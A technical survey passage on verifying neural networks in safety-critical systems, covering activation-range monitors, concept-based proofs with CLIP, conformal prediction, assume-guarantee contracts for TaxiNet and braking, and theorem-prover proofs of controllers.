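Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network that Audi had developed as a standby for a conventional driving system. The network reads camera images and computes the next point the car should head for and its orientation. The data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and different lanes.

They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, as long as the monitor raises no alarm. They couldn't prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in the same situation. They suspect the network is at fault, but the counterexamples may instead be layer values that no real image produces.

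Some concepts were missing from the late layer. A classifier that the team trained to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They explain that a network discards information on its way to the output if the output doesn't depend on it. A late cut leaves the verifier little to check, but an earlier one keeps more concepts readable, so the choice of layer is a trade-off. A missing concept can also be a warning about the network. If the late layer holds no information about neighbouring traffic, the network's output can hardly depend on that traffic, and the team expects that more data or an adversarial search would turn up a counterexample.

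Plain boxes were often too loose, so the team sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. Relations of this kind fixed the proof for the small example network. A layer of 100 neurons has only 99 such differences, far fewer than there are pairs, and the monitor can compute them in a single instruction. This makes neighbouring neurons a convenient choice, although they have no special connection.

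The paper gives no alarm rate, but an upper limit is simple to calculate. Suppose n images set the ranges and a new image comes from the same source. The new image falls outside a neuron's range only if its value is the lowest or highest of all n + 1, and the probability of that is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 images and 100 neurons, the probability of an alarm is at most about 2 per cent, and adding the 99 differences raises the limit to about 4 per cent. The reasoning holds only if the images that set the ranges come from outside the network's training set, since training may give training images unusual values. It also fails if those images all come from one drive, because frames from the same drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from another.

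### What an alarm protects against

The table shows what the method provides when the road really does bend right.

| | h detects the bend | h misses the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Values inside the box | proved not to steer far left | no proof and no alarm |
| Values outside the box | alarm, no proof | alarm, no proof |

An alarm means only that the proof doesn't apply to the current image. The network's answer may still be correct. If it isn't, the driver or a backup system has to take over, because the alarm doesn't provide a safe action. The dangerous case is when the network misses a bend in an image inside the box, because the driver or backup system then gets no warning.

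Since h is small, a car could also run it on every image and reject any far-left output when h detects a bend. This would give the same protection without a proof. The proof is more useful before deployment because it shows that this combination can't occur inside the box, so engineers needn't plan for how often the check would interrupt the car.

Most research on monitors aims instead to detect unusual inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that stores on/off patterns from the training data, and emphasizes that any pattern the monitor reports as new did not occur in that data. Such monitors can take a lot of memory to build. According to *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), building the formula for one layer of 84 neurons exhausted 8 gigabytes. *Outside the Box* (2019) detects novel inputs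 using boxes, which are much easier to build and check.

A monitor for a proof must raise an alarm for every value outside the proof's assumption, but some designs don't. One method in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) counts the neurons whose values fall outside their bounds and treats the input as abnormal only if the count exceeds a threshold. Tolerating a few such neurons reduces false alarms, but it also lets through values that the proof doesn't cover.

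Some assumptions are too complicated for a single monitor to check. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits a proof's assumptions into smaller ones that available monitors can check, and bounds the probability that the system is safe when assumptions fail. Its assumptions are about whole control systems, where engineers can also derive a monitor from the system's safety requirement instead of from data.

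### The 1 − γ correction

Cheng and colleagues later drop the assumption that h is perfect. They write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it, and weaken the claim to one that holds with probability 1 − γ. They also require every missed bend in the training data to have a safe output. False detections don't weaken the claim, but they make the verifier cover extra values, which can make the proof harder.

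γ is a share of all images, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose 10 per cent of images show a right bend and h misses 5 per cent of those. Then γ is 0.5 per cent and the claim holds with probability 99.5 per cent, but one right bend in 20 has no protection. If only 1 per cent of images showed a right bend and h missed half of them, γ would be the same. An engineer who cares about what happens on bends should therefore also report the miss rate among bends. Both numbers are estimates from labelled images and come with sampling error.

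### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a classifier for every concept takes many labels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes the concepts from CLIP instead. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when image and caption match. The team averaged the vectors for several captions about metallic objects to get a direction for "metallic". They then fitted a linear map from the last hidden layer of an image classifier, ResNet18, to CLIP's vectors. An image counts as more "metallic" than "ears" if its mapped vector points more towards the "metallic" direction than the "ears" direction.

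The properties they checked have the form "if the network predicts truck, then wheels outweigh ears". The prediction is the assumption and the comparison between concepts is the conclusion, so the check tests whether the network has sensible grounds for its answer. They formulated 522 comparisons from 18 concepts and ten classes, and tried to prove those that held for more than 95 per cent of the training images.

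Each check took at most a few seconds, because only one linear layer, with 512 inputs and ten outputs, comes after the cut. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible even for very large models, but their proofs involve only this last layer. As in the Audi study, a box around recorded values replaces the first contract.

They tried three kinds of box. The first covered all images that the network called trucks, the second covered only those it classified correctly, and the third used learned patterns, like Prophecy's, to divide the images into 11 smaller groups. Violations decreased from each kind to the next. Only three boxes had no violations, two for trucks and one for cars, and each contained a single point. They summarize that "properties hold only in small regions" and describe defining a region that contains only realistic images as an open challenge.

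A proof of this kind also depends on how well CLIP's directions match the words. The verifier proves something about a direction in CLIP's space, and statistical tests have to support the claim that the direction means "wheels". The proof relies on the linear map from ResNet18 to CLIP as well, which accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's values on test images. For one photograph of a plane, CLIP gave the right class, but the values mapped from ResNet18 gave "ship", the same wrong answer as ResNet18.

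Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same concepts to check a network as it ran, without proving anything. They compared each new image's concepts with the typical profiles of correct and incorrect answers, and detected misclassified and adversarial images with about 80 per cent accuracy. That rate would produce many false alarms for a classifier that is usually right. If the classifier were right on 97 per cent of 10,000 images, and the check were 80 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers, the check would flag 240 of the 300 errors along with 1,940 correct answers.

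### Three kinds of claim

These studies mix claims of different strength, which the table separates.

| Claim | Which inputs it covers | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for every input | all inputs that satisfy A | a change to the network |
| Guarantee conditional on a monitored assumption | all inputs that satisfy A and raise no alarm | a change to the network, or a monitor that misses violations |
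| Measured frequency | inputs from the same source as the test inputs, on average | a change to the network or to the source of inputs |

The far-left steering result is a conditional guarantee if A means "h detects a right bend". If A means that the road really bends right, the result also depends on γ, a measured frequency. The 80 per cent figure from Hu and colleagues is only a frequency.

### When failure rates add up

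Failure frequencies can be combined along a chain of contracts if they all refer to the same runs. Suppose engineers run a whole network on images from one source and check the condition at every cut. A piece fails on a run if its assumption holds but its guarantee doesn't. If each of 20 pieces fails on at most 1 per cent of the runs, at most 20 per cent of the runs contain any failure. On every other run, each condition leads to the next and the output is correct, by the same induction as in the sequential rule.

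This is called a union bound. The total reaches 20 per cent only if the failures all occur on different runs. It would be about 18 per cent if the failures were independent and 1 per cent if they always coincided. The bound holds however the failures are related, but it can be very loose. *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) applies it to forecasts with three components and also describes the result as loose.

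Probabilistic contracts go back at least to *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008). *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, assumptions and simulation tests in one argument. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂ over the same distribution of runs, their combination holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. A run on which a contract's assumption fails counts as satisfying that contract.

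The probabilities from tests are lower bounds with a confidence level, because a limited number of runs can all succeed by chance. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tool could report a success rate of at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, compared with only 93.3 per cent after 100 such runs at the same confidence. Combining two independent pieces of evidence multiplies their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give one at 99.8 per cent.

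If engineers already have runs of the whole system, they can count the wrong outputs directly, and this count is never higher than the number of runs in which some piece failed. Combining the pieces' failure rates is more useful when the evidence is of different kinds. Vin and colleagues simulated an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera system based on machine learning. They assumed that the radar and laser are accurate in the conditions their manufacturers specify. If two of the three readings are accurate, so is the median. This reasoning settled 35 per cent of the simulated situations without any tests.

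They then spent all their test time on the other 65 per cent. If the tests there supported a success rate of 90 per cent, the overall rate would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9, or 93.5 per cent. This weighting is valid because the two groups of situations don't overlap and their shares are known. After eight hours, the tool's lower bound on the probability that the car keeps a safe distance was 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent from testing the whole system. For a simulated drone, the bounds were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent. Part of the gain comes from trusting the manufacturers, and all the figures apply only to the simulator.

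Vin and colleagues also argue that after changing one component, engineers need to retest only that component. This is right for proved contracts but seems too optimistic for measured rates, because the changed component can alter the situations that the others encounter, and the rule requires all rates to refer to the same distribution of runs.

### Rates from different inputs don't chain

Suppose 1,000 inputs match a layer pattern σ, and 990 of them lead to an output that satisfies B. Suppose also that the other ten are the only inputs that satisfy the assumption A. Then A always leads to σ, and σ leads to B 99 per cent of the time, but A never leads to B.

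Both premises are true. The mistake is to treat "99 per cent" as a property of σ when it is an average over one particular group of inputs. A guarantee for every input still holds on any smaller group, but an average can change. If engineers measured the second step only on inputs that satisfy A, they would find a failure rate of 100 per cent, and the union bound would correctly give no guarantee.

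Knowing how common A is would help bound the failure rate where A holds. If a fraction *a* of the inputs that match σ also satisfy A, the failure rate among inputs that do both is at most 1 per cent divided by *a*. That is 2 per cent if A covers half of the inputs that match σ, 10 per cent if it covers a tenth, and 100 per cent in the example, where it covers a hundredth. Statistical methods that aim for accuracy within subgroups have the same difficulty. In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024), the bound on a subgroup's error grows with the inverse square root of the subgroup's frequency, so it is ten times looser for a subgroup that is 100 times rarer.

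Local robustness is one of the properties for which measured rates are least informative, because a data set may contain no image in the input box except the original. A pattern that holds for 99 per cent of test images therefore gives almost no evidence about that box, however large the test set is.

### Attacks and unfamiliar data

An attacker can produce the situation in the counterexample on purpose. If a network fails on one image in a million, random tests will probably miss the failure, but an attacker who can search for it may find it and use it every time. The measured failure rate then gives no protection, because the attacker's inputs don't come from the distribution on which engineers measured it.

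The proved part of the Audi result still holds under attack. For any image whose values lie in the box and in which h detects a right bend, the network doesn't steer far left. But an attacker could alter an image of a right bend so that h misses the bend while the values stay in the box. The proof doesn't cover this case, no alarm goes off, and γ doesn't limit how often an attacker can cause it.

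A change of surroundings has a similar effect without any attacker. On a mountain road, right bends may look different from those on the A9, and h may miss more of them. The proof about the later layers would still hold, but the old value of γ might be wrong. A sudden rise in alarms would be a useful sign of such a change, but a change could also go undetected, since unfamiliar images can produce values within the usual ranges.

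### What conformal prediction can restore

Conformal prediction guarantees a frequency without requiring the distribution of the inputs to be known. It uses a score that measures how badly an answer fits the truth, and a calibration set of cases with known answers. With 999 such cases and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 900th lowest score. A new case then scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 90 per cent. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

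*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies this to a chain of three language models that find names in a text, link them to entries in a database and assign each a type. A run counts as covered if every stage's score is within its threshold. When all stages share one threshold, this is true exactly when the highest score is within it, so Kotte calibrates that threshold on the highest score in each run. The table compares this with two ways of calibrating each stage separately. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and all the calibration data came from news text.

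| Method | News | Twitter | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| each stage at 90%, no correction | 86.5% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| each stage at 96.7%, union bound | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |
| one threshold for the worst stage | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |

The first row confirms that guarantees for separate stages do not together guarantee the whole chain. In a synthetic test with six stages, coverage fell to about 53 per cent, which is what six independent stages with 90 per cent coverage each would give.

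The advantage of the third row over the second is less clear. Kotte's theorem puts the coverage of the single threshold between 90 and 90.1 per cent for 1,000 calibration cases, so 96.4 per cent is surprisingly high. The upper limit normally requires that no two scores are equal, so ties may explain the gap. Coverage above the target is not a benefit in itself, since a looser threshold always provides it. When the target was 80 per cent, the single threshold covered only 76.6 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent for the union bound. With 500 test cases, chance could explain the shortfall.

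Neither joint method has a guarantee for Twitter or Wikipedia, because those texts aren't exchangeable with news. The thresholds happened to be loose enough for these texts. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) addresses such shifts by separating the first stage's error from the second's and weighting each separately in the final interval. This also shows which stage causes more of the error.

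Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average, and the counterexample still applies. In Kotte's news data, the single threshold covered every run in the four easier fifths but only 82 per cent in the hardest fifth. If an assumption A picked out hard cases, coverage would therefore fall below the promised 90 per cent. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) studies this problem.

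Conformal calibration could still improve Cheng and colleagues' method. Engineers could score each held-out image by the furthest any neuron falls outside its recorded range, widen the box to the calibrated threshold, and verify the later layers on the wider box. If verification succeeded, the alarm rate would be guaranteed to stay below a set limit for images from the same source, and the proof would cover any image that raises no alarm and in which h detects a bend. Engineers would still need to estimate missed bends separately.

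## The network as one component of a larger system

The contracts in earlier sections end at the network's output. Engineers usually need to verify a property of the larger system, such as that a car stops at a red light, which also depends on the camera, the brakes and the road. With assume-guarantee reasoning, they can treat the whole network as a single component and ask what it must guarantee for the system to be safe.

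### Robustness contracts for a braking system

The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, uses an automatic braking system as its example. A network reads the colour of a traffic light from camera images, and the braking system acts on its answer. The car must stop within three seconds whenever the light is red. Two contracts would together prove this:

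- **Brakes and vehicle:** whenever the network outputs "red", the car stops within three seconds.
- **Network:** whenever the image shows a red light, the network outputs "red".

An ordinary model checker, a program that explores every state of a model, can check whether the brakes meet their contract. The network's contract is harder to write down because "shows a red light", like "the road bends right", isn't a condition on pixels. Păsăreanu and her co-authors replace the network's contract with many robustness contracts. They group training images that have the same label and lie close together, and find the centre c and radius r of each group. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every image within r of c the same label as c.

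A real red light may produce an image outside every proved region, so the proposal adds run-time guards that detect such images and trigger a fail-safe action. The proposal also relies on the hypothesis that every image in a region shows a red light. A verifier can prove that the network answers "red" throughout the region, but the only evidence for the hypothesis is the closeness of the training images.

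Some contracts rule out only one particular mistake. For example, a contract might forbid calling a red light green but allow calling a green light yellow. The proofs in the proposal are for an ACAS Xu network. Starting from 2.7 million inputs with known answers, the team proved properties of 177 regions of the input space. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong answers. Because each input to this network has only five values, such regions can cover a noticeable part of the input space. They would probably cover very few of the images a car's camera records, since each image has many thousands of values.

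### Computing what the network must guarantee

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. Their example is TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

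The method needs a model with finitely many states. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of the line, on it or right of it, and points left, straight or right. This gives the network nine possible outputs, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands:

| Command | Outputs that trigger it |
|---|---|
| go straight | on the line, pointing straight; left of it, pointing right; right of it, pointing left |
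| turn right | left of the line, pointing straight or left; on it, pointing left |
| turn left | right of the line, pointing straight or right; on it, pointing right |

The computation has six steps:

1. Check the controller and the aircraft model with a perfect network, and fix any errors.
2. Remove the network, let its outputs take any value, and mark every breach of a safety property as an error.
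3. Hide the events that the assumption shouldn't mention.
4. Work backwards from the errors. If the system can reach an error from some state before the network gives another output, mark that state as an error too, because no network could prevent it.
5. Merge states that the remaining events can't tell apart. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
6. Delete the error state and the steps that lead to it. The remaining sequences form the assumption, along with any sequences that the system can never produce.

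If the assumption covers both the network's outputs and the aircraft's true states, the system is safe exactly when the camera and network together satisfy it. The assumption corresponds to the set W at a cut, but it describes sequences of outputs over time.

Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, but the network's output places it left of the line. The controller turns right, and in the model the aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe from there. Any of the three outputs that trigger a left turn is therefore safe, although only one is accurate. A single mistake doesn't break the safety properties in this model, but a second one immediately afterwards can.

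Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the assumption into local specifications, which list the acceptable outputs for each true position and heading. Engineers can test the network against these using single labelled images, without a sequence. The local specifications are at least as strict as the assumption, so a network that met them all would make the system safe. The researchers' industrial partner is using the specifications to help work out the network's requirements.

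The computation also works with finer models. With 101 distance intervals and three headings, the network has 303 possible outputs. The model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301, and computing it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### A monitor in place of the missing proof

To finish the proof, engineers would have to show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the network is complex and nobody can model every image the camera might record. They use the assumption as a runtime monitor instead. If the next output would violate it, the system goes into a fail-safe state.

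The monitor cannot access the aircraft's true position, so it uses a version of the assumption that mentions only the network's outputs. This can work because the modelled aircraft starts in a known state and responds to each command in exactly one way. In the coarse model, the assumption has seven states, and the aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading. The two counts appear to match in the six finer models too. The monitor therefore seems to use dead reckoning to calculate where the aircraft should be from its starting point and past commands, and then to block any output that would trigger an unsafe command there.

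This guarantee would hold even for a network that produced random outputs, though the system would soon stop the aircraft. The guarantee depends instead on the model of the aircraft. A real aircraft doesn't jump from one interval to the next at each command, and wind or a wet surface could push it away from the calculated position. The monitor would then allow or block outputs based on the wrong position. The proof also assumes that the fail-safe state is safe. If another sensor supplied the true position, engineers could use the fuller assumption and rely less on the calculated position.

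For TaxiNet, the missing premise is false. Păsăreanu and colleagues published error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, these rates imply that the network gives the accurate output about 31 per cent of the time and an acceptable one about 74 per cent. The probability of violating the assumption within the first two outputs is about 8 per cent. These figures treat position and heading errors as independent, as the published model does. In the team's calculations for two versions of the network, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. A better verifier couldn't prove the premise for this network, so the remaining options are to add a monitor or improve the network.

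### Measured error rates and activation guards

Another analysis of TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), estimates how likely a failure is. It replaces the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each output for each true state, measured on the same 11,108 images. The aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 of these images. The network classified 4,748 of them correctly but reported "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148, so the table's probabilities for that state are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the table depends only on the number of outputs, so the network can be any size.

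Measuring the rates separately for each true state reduces the risk that an overall average will hide a high error rate in one situation. The analysis still assumes that the images are independent samples from a source that never changes. It also draws a new error at random at each step, although glare or a skid mark could cause the same error in many consecutive images. Two consecutive errors can violate a safety property in the coarse model, so this simplification could make the system look safer than it is. The team's confidence intervals account only for the limited number of images.

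The team also added guards that check each image against activation rules. Prophecy learned these rules from TaxiNet's last few layers to predict wrong outputs. An image that matches a rule fails, and 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1 per cent) passed. After a failure the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6 per cent of the time. Consecutive pictures look alike, so the real figure is probably higher.

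For the guarded system, the team measured the error rates again on the images that passed the guards. Păsăreanu reports in the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the guards made the modelled system safer. They do this by lowering the error rate, but they do not guarantee an acceptable output for every image that passes.

She also suggests using robustness contracts as guards, so that the system accepts an output only after proving that no slight change to the image could alter it. This would help against adversarial images but would not catch outputs that are stable and wrong.

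### Feedback and the return of circularity

For some small networks, researchers have proved both halves of the argument. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this with Vehicle, a language for writing a network's specification once and translating it for several tools. If N is the network, S the software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety property, the two halves are

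ψ(N) and, for every controller f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The rest of the system assumes that the network satisfies the specification ψ, and Marabou proves that it does. The other half of the verification is a proof that a person constructs in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step.

Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the network reads the latest sensor measurement of the car's sideways position, sₜ, and the previous one, sₜ₋₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The specification is:

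if |sₜ| ≤ 3.25 and |sₜ₋₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) + 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁| < 1.25.

This brings back the circularity that a single pass through a network avoids. The network's guarantee applies only while the measurements stay within 3.25, and they stay there only if the network has steered well. Induction over time resolves the circularity, as in McMillan's circular rule.

Let pₜ be the car's true position. In the model, each new position is the old one plus the current velocity and wind speed, which gives

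pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + N(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) + d,

where d is the change in the wind. Suppose the last two measurements were within 3.25. The specification then says that N(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) equals −2sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + e for some e smaller than 1.25 in size, so

pₜ₊₁ = 2(pₜ − sₜ) − (pₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₁) + e + d.

The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25, e contributes less than 1.25, and d contributes at most 1, so the new position is less than 3 from the centre. The next measurement is therefore within 3.25, and the specification applies again. If the car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind, it stays within 3 units of the line forever. Even a wind that keeps growing stronger can't push it out, because only changes in the wind appear in the equation.

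Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe over unlimited time in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They contrast this with tools that calculate every state the system can reach, step by step. The step-by-step tools need less human work but rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

### Drug doses that never add up to too much

Their other example is a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its inputs are the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In a standard model of the body, a dose D produces the following concentration after time t:

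C(D, t) = D · kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

V is the patient's blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Under the network's specification, the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed a safe limit.

The proof assumes that each dose passes its peak before the next is given. After a new dose, the concentration left from earlier doses can only fall, and the new dose adds at most its peak. The total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses the prover's libraries for derivatives and exponentials. The network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and its developers used the specification to train it.

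The theorem rules out overdoses, but a network that always gave a dose of zero would also satisfy it. Proving that the treatment works would require another specification, such as a minimum concentration. The Rocq proof covers any positive values of the patient's kₐ, kₑ and V with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time, so a patient with different values needs a new check.

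### What must be trusted where two tools meet

The theorem prover has no copy of the network's weights. Its proof treats the network as an unknown function and assumes ψ, which Marabou has proved separately. The final theorem can be wrong if Marabou has a bug, if Vehicle translates ψ differently for the two tools, or if the deployed network isn't the one that Marabou checked. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle guards against the last problem by comparing the network file with a stored fingerprint. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet do this.

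The tools also differ in what they can express. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle represents them as rational numbers in Agda. This is sound only if the network doesn't use functions such as tanh. The team had to adapt the drug specification because Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities. Rounding in the deployed network could also break a guarantee that holds only by a small margin.

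An earlier paper, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), divides the work in a similar way but joins the parts by hand. It uses a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α, where α can include both a controller's choice and the differential equations for what happens next. To prove that φ holds however often α repeats, one finds a condition that every repetition preserves, which is again an induction over time.

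According to Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, that project proved the physical half in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and the neural half with a verifier called NCubeV. It obtained guarantees over unlimited time, but no program checked that the two halves fitted together. If one half measured an angle in degrees and the other in radians, for instance, both proofs could be correct and the conclusion false. Vehicle reduces this risk by generating both statements from one specification. However, NCubeV supports conditions with products and powers of variables, which Vehicle can express but can't yet pass to a verifier like NCubeV.

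Daggitt and colleagues hope to further reduce the need to trust verifiers by having them produce proofs that the theorem prover can check. These proofs wouldn't test whether the model of the physical world is accurate. If a patient's body eliminates the drug more slowly than modeled, the dose can be too high even when every formal step is correct.

Their approach treats the network as a single unit. They know of no practical system whose proof requires reasoning about the network's internals, but if one did, they expect that the network could be split into parts, each with its own specification. Engineers would then also need conditions at the points where the network is split.

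### Invariants that hold at every step

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate much of the induction. They start from a candidate invariant, a set of states that should contain the starting states, contain only safe states, and have no way out. Checking that there is no way out is the hard part. Zhou and Tripakis divide it with a condition they call a bridge:

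- From any state in the invariant, the network's output satisfies the bridge.
- If the bridge holds, the next state is in the invariant.

The bridge works like the intermediate condition in the sequential rule, but it has to relate the network's output to the state, because the state also affects the next step directly. The paper's example is a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then reset. The network outputs −1 for "add one" and 1 for "reset". A bridge that only requires the output to be −1 or 1 allows −1 when the counter is at 3, which would take it to 4. The bridge has to specify that the output is −1 when the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when it is at 3. Skip connections cause the same difficulty inside a network.

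Their algorithm builds the bridge from boxes. It starts with the whole invariant as one box and uses α,β-CROWN's bounding engine to bound the network's outputs over that box. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then checks whether every next state stays in the invariant. If the check fails, the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and tries again on the smaller boxes. If it finds a box from which every next state leaves the invariant, it reports that the candidate invariant is wrong.

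They tested this on networks that steer an object through a small two-dimensional space and compared it with giving Z3 the whole problem. The table shows some results for movement without noise.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone | Divided check |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 48 | 410 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 56 | 20 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | no answer after an hour | 0.8 seconds |
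| 1,024 | no answer after an hour | 1.9 seconds |

Across all 18 tests, half of them with noise, the divided check took at most 5.3 seconds. It proved 17 candidates and disproved one. Much of the speedup probably comes from being able to use a neural network verifier at all. Zhou and Tripakis tried to use such tools on the undivided problem but couldn't express it in them.

Disproving the candidate doesn't show that its network is unsafe, because a different invariant might work. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidates themselves and left finding them automatically to future work. The method may also struggle with more state variables, because each split produces four boxes in two dimensions but would produce 1,024 in ten. Like the drug proof, the method covers only safety. The object was supposed to reach a target, but a network that never moved it would pass the check.

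### Dividing a task into segments

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, also prove that the system makes progress. They divide the task itself, which is to drive a simulated model racing car around a track without hitting the walls. The car measures its distance to the walls with 1,081 laser rays. Every track is built from five types of segment: straight, left turn, right turn, sharp left and sharp right. A separate small network learns to drive each type.

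Each segment type has an entry region and an exit region, which are boxes of positions, speeds and angles. The proof has two parts:

- From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region safely within a limited number of steps.
- Every exit region leads directly into the entry region of every segment type.

Induction over segments shows that the car safely completes any finite track built from the five types. There are about 95 trillion possible tracks of 20 segments, but the proof needs only five checks of how the car drives and 25 of how segments join. Checking segments separately also keeps error from accumulating over the whole track, as it does in a tool that follows the car step by step, because the analysis of each segment starts from a fixed entry region. This works as long as the computed end of each segment fits inside that segment's exit region.

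An algorithm proposes the regions by running the simulated car many times, recording which states lead to crashes and which states follow from others, and looking for boxes consistent with these examples. As with CoVeNN's sampled targets, a badly chosen region can't cause a false proof.

The car has no map, so another network predicts the current segment type from the laser readings. This prediction can be wrong, for example when a sharp corner is still beyond the lasers' range and the readings look just like those from a straight segment. Ivanov and colleagues verify the predictor and the driving networks together instead of assuming that the prediction is correct, so the proof has to show that the car gets through the segment even when the wrong driving network is briefly in control. This makes each driving check harder, but it avoids the unproved premise in the TaxiNet work, where no proof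 covers the network that estimates the aircraft's position. Verifying the predictor is possible partly because laser distances can be calculated from the car's position and the shape of the walls, while nobody has a comparable formula for everything a camera might see on a taxiway.
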